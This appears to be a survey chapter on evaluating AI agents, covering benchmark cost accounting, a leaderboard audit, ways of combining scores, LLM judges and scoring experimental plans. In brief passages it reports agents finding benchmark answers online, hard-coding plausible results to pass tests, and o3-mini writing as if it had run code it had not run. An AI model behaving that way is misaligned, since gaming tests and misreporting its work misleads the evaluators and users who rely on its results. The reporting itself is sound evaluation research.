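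In later results, the gain from a larger reasoning budget depends on the model. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each model three attempts at 161 office and workflow tasks. When the reasoning budget went from low to high, the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all three times rose by 23.6 percentage points, while GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7.

Price is one reason for running each system only once. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $163 for a single HAL run on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs. Ndzomga suggests testing new systems only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems solved. This cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserves the ranking of systems, though it predicts their scores poorly when the scaffold is new. The money saved could pay for repeated runs.

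### What the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues also used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour that matches a written description. They applied it to 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, and separately to the airline tasks of τ-bench. Here are some of the findings:

- In eight cases, agents found the benchmark's own answers online instead of solving the task.
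- On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.
- Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.
- In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met an obstacle that was not its fault, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.
- Agents that checked their results with tools were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark.

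The finding about checks suggests that some calls are useful even though an efficiency ratio would count them as waste. But the finding is only a correlation, and agents may be more likely to check their work when a task is already going well.

People who reviewed samples of the flagged transcripts agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. Nobody measured how much the tool missed, so these behaviours may be more common than reported.

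The most useful discovery was that the official τ-bench code included a scaffold that showed the model a few worked examples, some of them from the test set. The team found this only after spending about $1,000 on runs, and then withdrew the results. They would probably never have found it by looking at accuracy alone.

### The audit of November 2026

Reading the logs did not catch every error. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), Yangze Liu recalculated parts of HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard from their published files, without running any agent, and found four errors. None produced an error message or an obviously impossible number.

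HAL's software logs each model call twice, once in a wrapper library and once in the provider's own code, and the cost column added the two entries together. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 were listed at exactly double their real cost and 46 were listed correctly. One Claude Opus 4.1 run on the airline tasks cost $74.99 but was listed at $149.98, and the higher figure is still on a stored copy of HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page. According to the same page, its costs also ignore caching, which separately overstates them.

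The error depends on the scaffold and the provider, so it affects some systems and not others, as in the example of Q and S. It can therefore change the shape of the frontier, which a doubling of every cost would not. On SciCode, the recorded costs were correct for the ten runs with the Zero Shot scaffold and about double the real cost for most runs with other scaffolds. The $1.74 system uses Zero Shot and the $111.11 system does not, so the real gap between them may be 32-fold instead of 64-fold. Liu did not check Online Mind2Web, but even if the $1,577 there is double the real cost and the $171 is correct, the more expensive system still cost more than four times as much.

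τ-bench scores a conversation only if the agent calls a tool that ends it or the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. HAL's general-purpose scaffold, the Generalist, often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and the software stored the run as a failure. Only 51% of the Generalist's runs were graded, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for the benchmark.

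Liu graded the missing runs offline by the benchmark's own rules, on the 41 tasks whose solution reads or changes the database. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Over the nine models that ran in both scaffolds, a 13-point lead for Tool-Calling became a tie. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
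| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

Much of the rise comes from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark passes these if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would pass. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. The correction therefore shows that the published comparison was unfair, but it is weaker evidence that the Generalist is good at the job. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues found between general and specialised scaffolds on CORE-Bench and SWE-bench does not depend on this grader. However, three of their 36 comparisons of reasoning effort used the Generalist on the airline tasks, so those results do depend on it.

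To find the correct final database, the τ-bench grader carries out the reference actions in the same environment the agent used. The environment adds them to its list of actions, which HAL saved as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, but its record contained the complete correct sequence.

This is a particular problem for process measures, because counting the calls in these records, or scoring them against a reference sequence, would partly score the answer key. When Liu replayed the recorded actions, they reproduced the recorded score in 70% of the records with at least two substantive reference actions. Removing the grader's actions raised that share to 92%. Deleting actions from the end of each record would not remove them all, because some records have the grader's actions in the middle.

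**Scores that change when someone grades the same run again.** τ²-bench lets users apply a newer grader to old trajectories. Liu tested this in three domains:

| Domain | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Announced corrections to the grading code | 4 of 136 pairs of submissions swapped places, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth to joint fifth |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks, without a warning that scores were no longer comparable | 77 of 800 results flipped, and scores moved by between −7 and +2.5 points |
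| Telecom | The software misread the type of four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

The banking corrections were legitimate and well documented, but they changed the ranking. A leaderboard that mixes scores from the old and new graders therefore compares systems on different tests, even if both graders are reasonable.

### The maintainers' response and the proposed checks

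Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, the maintainers replied that they had reproduced all three. They had already added notices to the leaderboard that the cost figures count some responses twice, that the Generalist's airline scores are a lower bound and that users should remove the reference actions from the records. By November 3, the maintainers had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived files, and the τ-bench and τ²-bench projects had not replied to Liu's reports.

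Liu proposes five checks:

1. Publish the share of runs that reached the grader beside each score.
2. Add up costs from the top-level log entries only, and print the ratio between the total over all entries and that figure. A ratio of exactly two points to double counting.
3. Label each recorded action with its source: the agent, the simulated user or the grader.
4. Name the version of the grader and the task data behind each score, and publish the changes whenever someone grades old runs again.
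5. Put a file of known errors inside each archive, since a notice on a website does not reach people who have already downloaded the data.

All five checks take little effort, and each of the first four would have exposed at least one of the errors. The fifth only tells readers about errors that someone has already found. Most readers who saw "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have stopped before comparing scaffolds. The checks don't replace recalculating scores independently, because the wrong rule can be applied even when a log labels every action correctly. Liu's first audit missed 73 graded runs of the Generalist because it looked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record. Liu later published a correction.

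The audit covers two leaderboards, so it can't show how common such errors are elsewhere. Liu expects more of them because other benchmarks also have separate teams that write the scaffold, the logging software and the grader and update them at different times. That is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it with a wider survey.

### Short tests and long sessions

Even a correct cost figure may say little about what a system will cost in daily use, because benchmark runs tend to be short. Park and colleagues compared their own benchmark runs with two public collections of sessions in which people used Claude Code and Codex for their work. The ranges cover the different models:

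| Source | Average length (tokens) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 19,000–43,000 | 8–63 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 28,000–62,000 | 10–72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 23,000–50,000 | 11–62 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 29,000–47,000 | 10–17 |
| TraceLab (real use) | 99,000 | 84 |
| FreeInference (real use) | 140,000 | 87 |

A run's cost grows faster than its length because the model re-reads the record at every step. If a benchmark run has 40 steps and its record grows steadily to 40,000 tokens, the model reads about 20,000 tokens per step on average, or 0.8 million in total. In a real session of 85 steps whose record grows steadily to 120,000 tokens, it reads about 5.1 million. The session's record is three times as long, but re-reading it costs more than six times as much. In the data that Park and colleagues analysed, cached reading rose from 13% of the cost in the shortest benchmark runs to 53%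 in the longest, and from 30% to 73% in real use.

The ranking of systems by cost could change as well. A model that writes little but makes many calls may be cheap on a short benchmark but expensive in a long session, where it re-reads a long record at every call. A real session may also contain several unrelated tasks, so its cost is not directly comparable with that of one benchmark task. A user who starts a new session for each task will probably pay closer to the benchmark figure. Park and colleagues conclude that the field needs a benchmark designed to measure cost and leave building one to future work.

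## Ways of combining several measures into one judgement

Someone choosing between two agents may have several measures for each and still need to make a single decision. Suppose two agents answer the same 100 questions. Agent X gets 80 right at $0.10 a run, but 30 of those answers are ungrounded, meaning that nothing its tools returned supports them. Agent Y gets 70 right at $0.20 a run, and only 5 of those are ungrounded.

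| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 70 | X |
| Right and grounded answers | 50 | 65 | Y |
| Cost per run | $0.10 | $0.20 | X |
| Cost per right and grounded answer | $0.20 | $0.31 | X |

### What each method assumes

A **profile** lists the scores separately. X has an accuracy of 80%, with 62.5% of its right answers grounded, at $0.10 a run. Y has an accuracy of 70%, with 93% of its right answers grounded, at $0.20 a run. A profile doesn't weight the scores, so readers have to choose between the models themselves, which is hard with nine scores and thirteen models.

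A **weighted sum** multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It assumes that a gain on one measure can always make up for a loss on another, so low cost can make up for bad grounding. It also needs every measure on the same scale, and the choice of scale can decide the winner. For example, with equal weights for accuracy, grounding and cost, X leads Y by 0.725 to 0.710 if a $0.40 run scores 0 for cost and a free run scores 1. If a $1 run scores 0 instead, Y leads by 0.810 to 0.775.

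A **product** multiplies the scores, so a zero on any measure makes the total zero, and halving any score halves the total. Accuracy times the grounded share gives 0.50 for X and 0.65 for Y. Multiplying by the first cost score as well puts X ahead again, 0.375 to 0.325.

A **gate** gives no credit to a run that fails a check, whatever its other scores, as in Procedure-Aware Evaluation. With a gate on grounding, Y beats X by 65 to 50. This assumes that an ungrounded right answer is worth no more than a wrong one. A company can also apply a gate to a whole system, for example by rejecting any agent with less than 90% of its right answers grounded, which would rule out X.

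A **frontier** leaves out only the systems that another system beats on every measure, so it needs no weights. The result still depends on which measures the evaluator includes. X beats Y on both accuracy and cost, so Y drops out. If grounded accuracy replaces accuracy, both agents stay. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) applies this method to tests in which people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them. With coding, mathematics and instruction-following as separate measures, three models were on the frontier. Under the paper's definition, adding a measure can never remove a system from the frontier, so a long list of measures may leave the reader with almost as many options as before.

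### What the user has to decide

The choice between X and Y depends mainly on two numbers. Let V be the value in dollars of a right and grounded answer, and let u be the fraction of that value that an ungrounded right answer keeps. Over 100 runs, after costs, the agents are worth

X: (50 + 30u) · V − 10  and  Y: (65 + 5u) · V − 20

Y is therefore the better choice when

(15 − 25u) · V > 10

If an ungrounded answer is worth nothing, Y is better whenever a grounded answer is worth more than about $0.67. If an ungrounded answer is worth 30% as much as a grounded one, that threshold rises to $1.33. If it is worth 60% or more, X is better no matter how much a grounded answer is worth. A lawyer who has to cite a source for every claim would probably choose Y, and someone who can quickly check each answer would choose X.

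The formula gives no credit for a wrong answer but doesn't penalize any harm it does. If wrong answers do harm, that counts against Y, which gives 30 wrong answers while X gives 20.

Cost per grounded answer has the same limits as cost per solved task. It favours X, which suits a user with a fixed budget and plenty of questions to ask. It is a poor summary for a user who needs answers to 100 particular questions, because X leaves 50 of them without a grounded answer.

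*Utility is in the Eye of the User*, a 2020 critique of leaderboards, argues that no single ranking can suit everyone because users differ. It recommends that leaderboards publish the figures that matter in practice, so that users can rank models themselves.

### How published tests combine their scores

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) takes a plain average of four scores. The software, developed at Apple, writes test scenarios from the descriptions of a set of tools. An LLM judge then scores the tool calls in each scenario on whether a tool was needed, whether the right tools were chosen, whether their order was sensible and whether the arguments were correct. The judge also records overuse, but the average leaves it out because the team considers it more important whether a tool was needed at all. A scenario with a few redundant calls can therefore score nearly as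 well as one without them.

An average can also stay high despite a single serious error. Suppose a scenario has one call, with a misspelled parameter name. The judge's instructions require near-zero marks for the name and for its value, type and format. If the other two argument marks are perfect, the argument score is about 0.33. Order does not apply to a single call, and the other two scores are 1, so the average is 0.78, although a real tool would probably reject the call. The minimum of the three scores is 0.33. Their harmonic mean, a type of average that gives low scores more influence, is 0.60.

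Over all the scenarios, the average was 0.911, the harmonic mean 0.851 and the minimum 0.781. The choice of rule hardly changed the ranking of the seven tool sets. Compared with the average, the harmonic mean swapped only the bottom two, and the minimum swapped only second and third. The choice would matter more for a pass mark, since the overall score would pass a threshold of 0.80 under the average but fail it under the minimum. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for writing scoring criteria to fit each task, offers a similar choice and recommends the minimum for safety-critical work, where one failed step disqualifies the run.

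*FinTrace* (2026), a test of financial research with 247 tools, averages nine measures. Its weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, scored only 0.109 for choosing the right tools, but its average was 0.412. More than half of that came from perfect scores on the two efficiency measures, which it got by making very few calls. The scaling also raised the average, because six of the measures are marks from 1 to 5 divided by 5, so the worst possible mark still earns 0.2. If the worst mark earned 0, the model's average would be about 0.29.

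Several teams keep safety out of the average. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability but treat safety as a separate hard limit, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have an excellent average. Ye and colleagues use a gate and a weighted sum together in Claw-Eval:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery from tool errors)

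Safety is 0 if the agent takes any action the task forbids, and 1 otherwise. Minor and severe violations count the same, on the grounds that nobody can partly deploy an agent that takes one forbidden, irreversible action. The team also records the type of each violation, so others can apply milder penalties without rerunning the agents.

Sharma and colleagues use a softer gate. They calculate a weighted average of the check scores, then cap it at the lowest score on any critical check. An agent with an average of 85 and a 40 on a critical check gets 40, while a strict gate might give it 0.

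### Compliance beside accuracy

*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, EACL 2026) reports process and accuracy as two separate scores. For each task, a person writes a list of yes-or-no questions about the steps an agent should take, such as whether it opened the page with the race results. An LLM judge reads the whole trajectory and answers the questions. The process score, called compliance, is the percentage of yes answers, with either equal weights or more weight on the riskier steps.

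In one task, the agent had to add up the points that Formula 1 drivers older than 28 scored in a particular race. GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but did the sum itself instead of running code, which the list required, and its weighted compliance was 84. GPT-4.1-mini chose the wrong drivers and gave a wrong answer, but its weighted compliance was 97. GPT-4.1 missed one of the 12 steps, and GPT-4.1-mini probably also missed only one, given its score. With equal weights both would then score 92, so the 13-point gap would come entirely from penalising a skipped tool more than a reasoning error.

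On 15 tasks from GAIA, a set of research questions, GPT-4.1-mini had much higher weighted compliance than o3-mini (70.2 against 44.3) but solved one fewer task (five against six). The sample is too small to rank the two on accuracy. Gritta and colleagues recommend using several kinds of measure and having people examine the runs where compliance and accuracy disagree. The disagreement could come from a shortcut by the agent, a mistake in the list, or a valid route that the list's writer did not foresee. Many of these runs would get a middling mark on a single combined score, which would make them harder to find.

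The study also recommends that domain experts write the lists and set the weights, and that people check the judge on the task it will be used for, which makes the method expensive. The study covers 20 tasks and 133 process questions.

### Are the weights arbitrary?

Someone has to invent the weights in a combined score, and critics object to this. Ranking by accuracy alone also uses weights, since it gives every other measure a weight of zero. An evaluator can test how much the choice of weights matters by recalculating the ranking with other weights.

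*StoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that run an online shop, gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. When the weights were changed to 50% for business results and 40% for reliability, the top four models and the bottom one kept their places, but GPT-5.6 Sol overtook Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which covers investment-banking work, no model moved more than one place when the team changed the weights. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how models change their writing style when prompted, reports that its top four are stable but that the order of the top three depends on the weights. Large differences between systems usually survive a change of weights, but small ones often do not, which is awkward for buyers because they tend to be choosing between systems with similar scores.

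These tests can also be less reassuring than they look. Ye and colleagues varied the weight on completion from 0.5 to 1.0 and found the ranking by average score almost unchanged. But they introduced no tool errors in their main runs, so their formula gave every run full marks for recovery. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the weights would affect the ranking when tools fail.

The choice of measures can matter more than the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of more than 4,500 models on six benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks measured nearly the same ability, so it counted twice. When the team kept only three benchmarks with little overlap, just five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. The same problem affects lists of process checks. Sharma and colleagues warn that a message that breaks one rule can lose marks under two of their checks.

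Some evaluators derive weights from examples. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) learns them from plans whose order of quality is already known, though the team itself chose to give effectiveness 70 points and efficiency 30. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed test for robots and other physical agents, recommends publishing each score separately, trying at least three sets of weights and reporting any systems whose rank changes.

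### Picking the flattering measure

With more measures, a developer has more chances to find one that favours its own system. If two systems are equally good and an evaluator compares them on five independent measures, the chance that a given system leads on at least one by luck is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

The usual remedy is to fix the main measure, the weights and the gates before the runs start, and to publish every separate score afterwards. Fixing the rule does not protect completely, because a developer may already know from earlier tests which rule suits its system. Publishing the scores lets others apply a different rule if the data are detailed enough.

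Averages are enough to recalculate a weighted sum, as *StoreBench* did, but not to recalculate a gate. Suppose a developer reports that 80% of an agent's answers are right and that 65% of all its answers are grounded. The share that pass a gate requiring both could be anything from 45% to 65%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. To calculate it, a reader needs the result of each check on each run.

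### Errors by the judge

Process checks often rely on an LLM judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the total. Ye and colleagues gave a judge the full record of tool calls and the grading code, but the judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their program had found. If a judge missed ungrounded answers at the same rate, it would pass about 63 of X's answers and 67 of Y's. These errors alone would shrink Y's lead from 15 answers to 4.

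A program can check an exact rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, more reliably than a judge can. When Ye and colleagues also gave the judge the server logs, it did no better, missing the same 12 violations and raising two false alarms.

Some questions, such as whether a search result supports a conclusion, need judgement, and an evaluator can at least test the judge by comparing it with another. In *FinTrace*, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge swapped only two pairs of adjacent models in a ranking of 13, but one pair was GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in second and third place. Karumuri and colleagues found that a second judge gave nearly the same average score for tool calls but scored the coherence of the conversations about 0.16 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. They report coherence separately, so this disagreement does not affect the tool-calling score.

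*ClawEnvKit* (2026), which generates test environments for agents, limits the judge to 55% of the score. Its stated aim is for fixed programs to decide most of every score, but under this limit they could decide as little as 45%.

### When the score becomes a target

Developers train and adjust their systems to raise the scores people watch, and a model can raise a process score by describing good work it has not done. Prompting has raised rubric scores for experimental planning without raising accuracy. In tests by Gritta and colleagues, o3-mini often wrote as if it had run code or gathered data when it had not. They therefore instruct their judge to count a tool as used only if the call appears in the log.

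Logged calls are harder to fake than text, but a model can still make calls it does not need, and Gritta and colleagues warn that even good judges can miss these. Giving credit only when the answer is correct removes most of the benefit of making such calls, because a run with an impressive process and a wrong answer then scores zero.

Efficiency scores can reward a model for doing very little. FinTrace trained Qwen3-8B on good examples of financial research, and its score for choosing the right tools rose from 0.22 to 0.58. Its step efficiency fell from 0.92 to about 0.86, because it made five or more calls per question instead of about two. A developer maximising efficiency alone would have had reason to keep the original model, which was worse at choosing tools.

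## Scoring experimental plans by rubric and expert judgement

A combined score usually includes a check on whether the final answer is right, but a plan for an experiment seldom allows such a check. Suppose a team has invented a way of training small language models and wants to know whether it makes them better at school mathematics. The team could test the models on a well-known set of word problems or write new problems, and it could compare its method with the best existing one or with several cheaper ones. More than one of these designs would be sound, so a grader using an answer key with only one design would mark the others wrong.

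Some faults in a plan appear only when someone runs the experiment. For example, the word problems may turn out to be so easy that every model solves 98% of them, which leaves the new method little room to do better. A careful reader can find other faults in advance. If the plan tests each model on 50 problems and the new method raises accuracy from 70% to 74%, the experiment would probably miss the improvement, because chance alone will typically move the measured difference by about nine points.

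A plan with either fault can still read well, with a clear hypothesis, named baselines (the existing methods that the new one has to beat) and a discussion of its limitations. But if the test problems were also in the training data, the experiment would measure memory instead of skill. Evaluators therefore ask people or language models to judge plans, and then have to decide how far to trust those judgements.

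### TIDE-Bench's experiment cards

ExpoDesign is the TIDE-Bench task in which a system uses search and code to turn a vague brief into an experimental plan. To build it, Li and colleagues sampled papers in computer science and other technical subjects and paired each with a brief written by a person or a model. The system has to fill in what the brief leaves open, including the metrics, a weak and a strong baseline, and some preliminary results. It returns the plan as an experiment card, a structured file with a field for each part.

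Kimi K2, the judge, scores each card from 1 to 5 on the quality of the design, the design's plausibility given what the tools returned, and whether the conclusions follow from the results. The overall score is the average of the three.

| System | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.785 |
| GPT-5 | 4.680 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.032 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.984 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.831 |
| Tool-Star | 2.531 |
| GPT-4o | 2.523 |
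| Search-R1 | 1.773 |

The gap between the top two models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and the rest is probably real, since these two also have by far the best scores on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the mathematics sets. But Li and colleagues report no check of the judge against human experts, so we know how highly Kimi K2 rated the cards but not whether a scientist would want to run the experiments.

GPT-5.4 also scores close to the maximum, losing an average of 0.645 of the 15 available points per card, which leaves newer models little room to score higher. If the judge gave only whole marks, at least 35% of GPT-5.4's cards received all 15 points.

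The average mixes process with outcome, because one of the three marks depends on the tools. Suppose one card has an excellent design to which its tools contributed nothing, with marks of 5, 1 and 5. Another has a mediocre design with well-used searches, with marks of 3, 5 and 5. The second card averages 4.33 and the first 3.67, although most researchers would rather run the first experiment.

GPT-5.4's result is hard to interpret for this reason. It hardly ever called a tool on the six question sets, yet its average of 4.785 on the cards is possible only if its tool mark averaged at least 4.355, because the other two marks cannot exceed 5. Either it used tools far more often when it planned experiments, or the judge gave high tool marks to cards that relied little on tools. Li and colleagues also call this mark "tool-grounded plausibility" in one place and "tool success" in another, which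 are different measures because a search can succeed without supporting the plan.

TIDE-Bench's efficiency measure, quality divided by calls, suits plans even less than it suits answers. The worst possible card scores 1, so after a single call its efficiency is 1, which is higher than the 0.8 of a card that scores 4.8 after six calls.

### Scoring a plan against the published experiment

An evaluator can give the judge a firmer basis for scoring by supplying the experiment that the researchers ran. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 machine-learning papers from three leading conferences. Its test, SCOPE, gives a model the research question, the related work and a detailed description of the new method, but withholds the experiments. The model has to plan the main experiment, the ablation studies (which remove one part of the method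 at a time to show what it contributes) and any further analysis, and choose the datasets, baselines and metrics.

GPT-5.2 compares each of these six parts with the paper's own and marks it from 0 to 5, for a total of 30. A part scores 0 if the model invents a dataset or baseline, picks a metric that does not fit the task or breaks a stated constraint. These are the results for four of the seven models, without web search:

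| Model | Planning (of 15) | Datasets, baselines and metrics (of 15) | Total (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 11.8 | 6.8 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4 | 6.8 | 18.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok-4 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 12.6 |

The models were better at deciding which experiments to run than at choosing what to run them on. Search did not help. Five of the seven models' total scores did not change significantly, and GPT-5.2's fell from 18.2 to 16.8. Liu and colleagues conclude that the choice of datasets, baselines and metrics is the main bottleneck.

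### A sound plan that differs from the paper's

The scoring rules may have produced part of that bottleneck. When the judge marks the planning half, it ignores dataset names, so a plan loses no marks for using a different but suitable dataset. In the other half, a plan that misses every key dataset gets 1 out of 5 for datasets, even if its alternatives are relevant to the task. The same rule applies to baselines. SCOPE counts a dataset or baseline as key if the paper uses it in the main experiment and at least two other experiments.

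Take the team with the new training method, and suppose its paper used GSM8K throughout and compared the method with two earlier ones. A model, unaware of this, plans to use another respected set of word problems and two other established training methods. If the rest of the plan matches the paper, it earns 4 for each kind of experiment and 4 for metrics, but 1 for datasets and 1 for baselines:

4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 18

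A plan that happened to make the same choices as the paper would score 24. The sound alternative scores slightly below Claude's average, so a total of 18 could come from either a flawed plan or a good one that made different choices.

As an exception, the rubric lets a judge give 5 for datasets if it considers the plan's choices better than the paper's. The mark could therefore jump from 1 to 5 depending on whether the judge sees the alternatives as equally good or slightly better, and experts might well disagree about that. Liu and colleagues also describe the penalty inconsistently, since another passage gives 0 for missing every key dataset.

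They checked the judge against one human expert on 60 plans. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.73 for baselines to 0.80 for ablation studies. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. These scores are good, but they had revised the rubric and the prompt until the judge agreed with the expert, apparently on the same 60 plans, so agreement on new plans would probably be lower. Because they used only one expert, we don't know how closely two experts would have agreed. Where the judge and the expert differed on datasets and baselines, the judge tended to be stricter, which supports the suspicion that it marks sensible alternatives too low.

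Liu and colleagues also built OptED, a workflow in which a model first chooses its datasets and baselines, then plans the experiments, with search tools and a checklist at each stage. It raised GPT-5.2's score from 16.8 with ordinary search to 20.5. Some of the checklist repeats the judge's criteria, such as the rule that an ablation study should change one thing at a time, so a model could gain marks by learning what the judge looks for. That seems to explain little of the gain, because removing the written norms lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.16 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 0.70. Nobody ran the plans, so the study does not show whether a plan that scores 20 leads to a better experiment than one that scores 17.

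### Design, implementation and conclusion

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has agents run experiments as well as design them, on 461 tasks from 51 papers. The agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. A judge scores the agent's design, implementation and conclusion separately against the paper's, and a program tests whether the code runs.

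The best system, o3-mini in the OpenHands scaffold, scored 18.4% for design, 20.3% for implementation and 21.0% for conclusions. It got all three fully right in 1.4% of tasks, and in 0.5% of tasks it did so with code that ran. These results are out of date, because the models are from early 2025 and later agents are much better at engineering.

The separate scores are still useful. Kon and colleagues found that agents often wrote plausible conclusions without a valid experiment, and a conclusion score alone would give credit for these. They therefore also count a conclusion only when the design is correct. A similar rule would help with TIDE-Bench's third mark, since a card's conclusions can follow from results its author made up.

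EXP-Bench is at least as strict as SCOPE about plans that depart from the paper. Its design score is the share of the paper's design criteria that the agent met, so a plan using the alternative word problems would lose marks wherever a criterion names GSM8K. Kon and colleagues also classify steps that the paper did not include, such as an extra network or additional settings, as a type of design error. Many of these steps were probably pointless, but comparing a plan with the paper cannot show which ones were useful extra controls. SCOPE does allow a 5 for a plan that improves on the paper.

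### Length, presentation and a second judge

A judge without a reference experiment does not have this problem, but it relies more on its own judgement. Language model judges tend to favour longer and better-presented work. This matters for plans because a plan is only text, and a longer one can mention more baselines and limitations.

Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, took precautions against this when they graded agents on physics experiments with simulated instruments. They removed anything that identified the agent. They also hid its private reasoning from the judge, because commercial systems show reasoning in different formats, and told the judge to prioritize sound methods and correct numbers over good explanations. Li and colleagues describe no similar precautions for the experiment cards.

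Cai and colleagues then had a second model, GPT-5.4, regrade 207 of the 1,850 runs that GPT-5.2 had graded from 0 to 4. The two models gave the same score in 163 cases (79%). GPT-5.4 scored one point higher in 37 cases, two points higher in one and one point lower in six, so its scores were 0.16 points higher on average. The top two and bottom two systems kept their ranks.

The audit's two judges were not fully independent. In the first of the two grading stages, a model reviews the agent's code, and both judges read that same review, so any mistake in it would have misled both. They also both come from OpenAI and may share preferences. Cai and colleagues plan a wider comparison with human graders but have not done one.

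Even so, the audit gives a rough idea of how much a score can depend on the judge. In TIDE-Bench, GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5 by 0.105 on a scale of the same width, which is less than the average difference between Cai and colleagues' two judges. A judge that was more lenient to both systems by the same amount would not change their order, but a judge that preferred one system's style could.

An evaluator can easily test for these biases by padding a plan with empty but well-written paragraphs and seeing whether its score rises. They can also plant a serious flaw, such as test problems that also appear in the training data, and see whether the score falls. A judge that fails either test should not rank plans, even if it agrees well with another judge.

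### Experts who know the question

The best-qualified judge of an experiment may be someone who has spent months on the same question. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to give their research questions to an agent and then review its work. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to TabPFN, a model for tables, no longer resemble earlier data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for computing. Because neither paper was public, the agent could not look up the answers.

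One author of each paper reviewed the agent's paper as if for a major conference:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. The reviewers objected to the choice of data, to conclusions that did not follow and to the writing. In the TabPFN paper, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and argued that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

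Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. A judge marking the plans on the first day might well have approved them, but problems appeared later. The Personas agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it got some basic positive results from the first and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent dropped six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests. Scoring only the written plans would have missed these decisions, so a good plan is weak evidence that an agent will carry it out well.

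The agents could also use AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the experts. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, though it usually chose "weak reject" where the experts chose "reject" or "strong reject". One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports.

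This does not show that AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. A proper test would include good papers too. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that AI reviewers rated an agent's papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop, but it did not calibrate those ratings against human decisions, so such a test would help there.

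### How far to trust the experts

Expert judgement has its own biases. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they might have undervalued a different approach. SCOPE has the same problem, but a person can recognise a good alternative and explain why it is good. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly.

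Ordinary blind review would remove some of these biases but is unreliable in other ways. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which a leading conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that reviewers accept.

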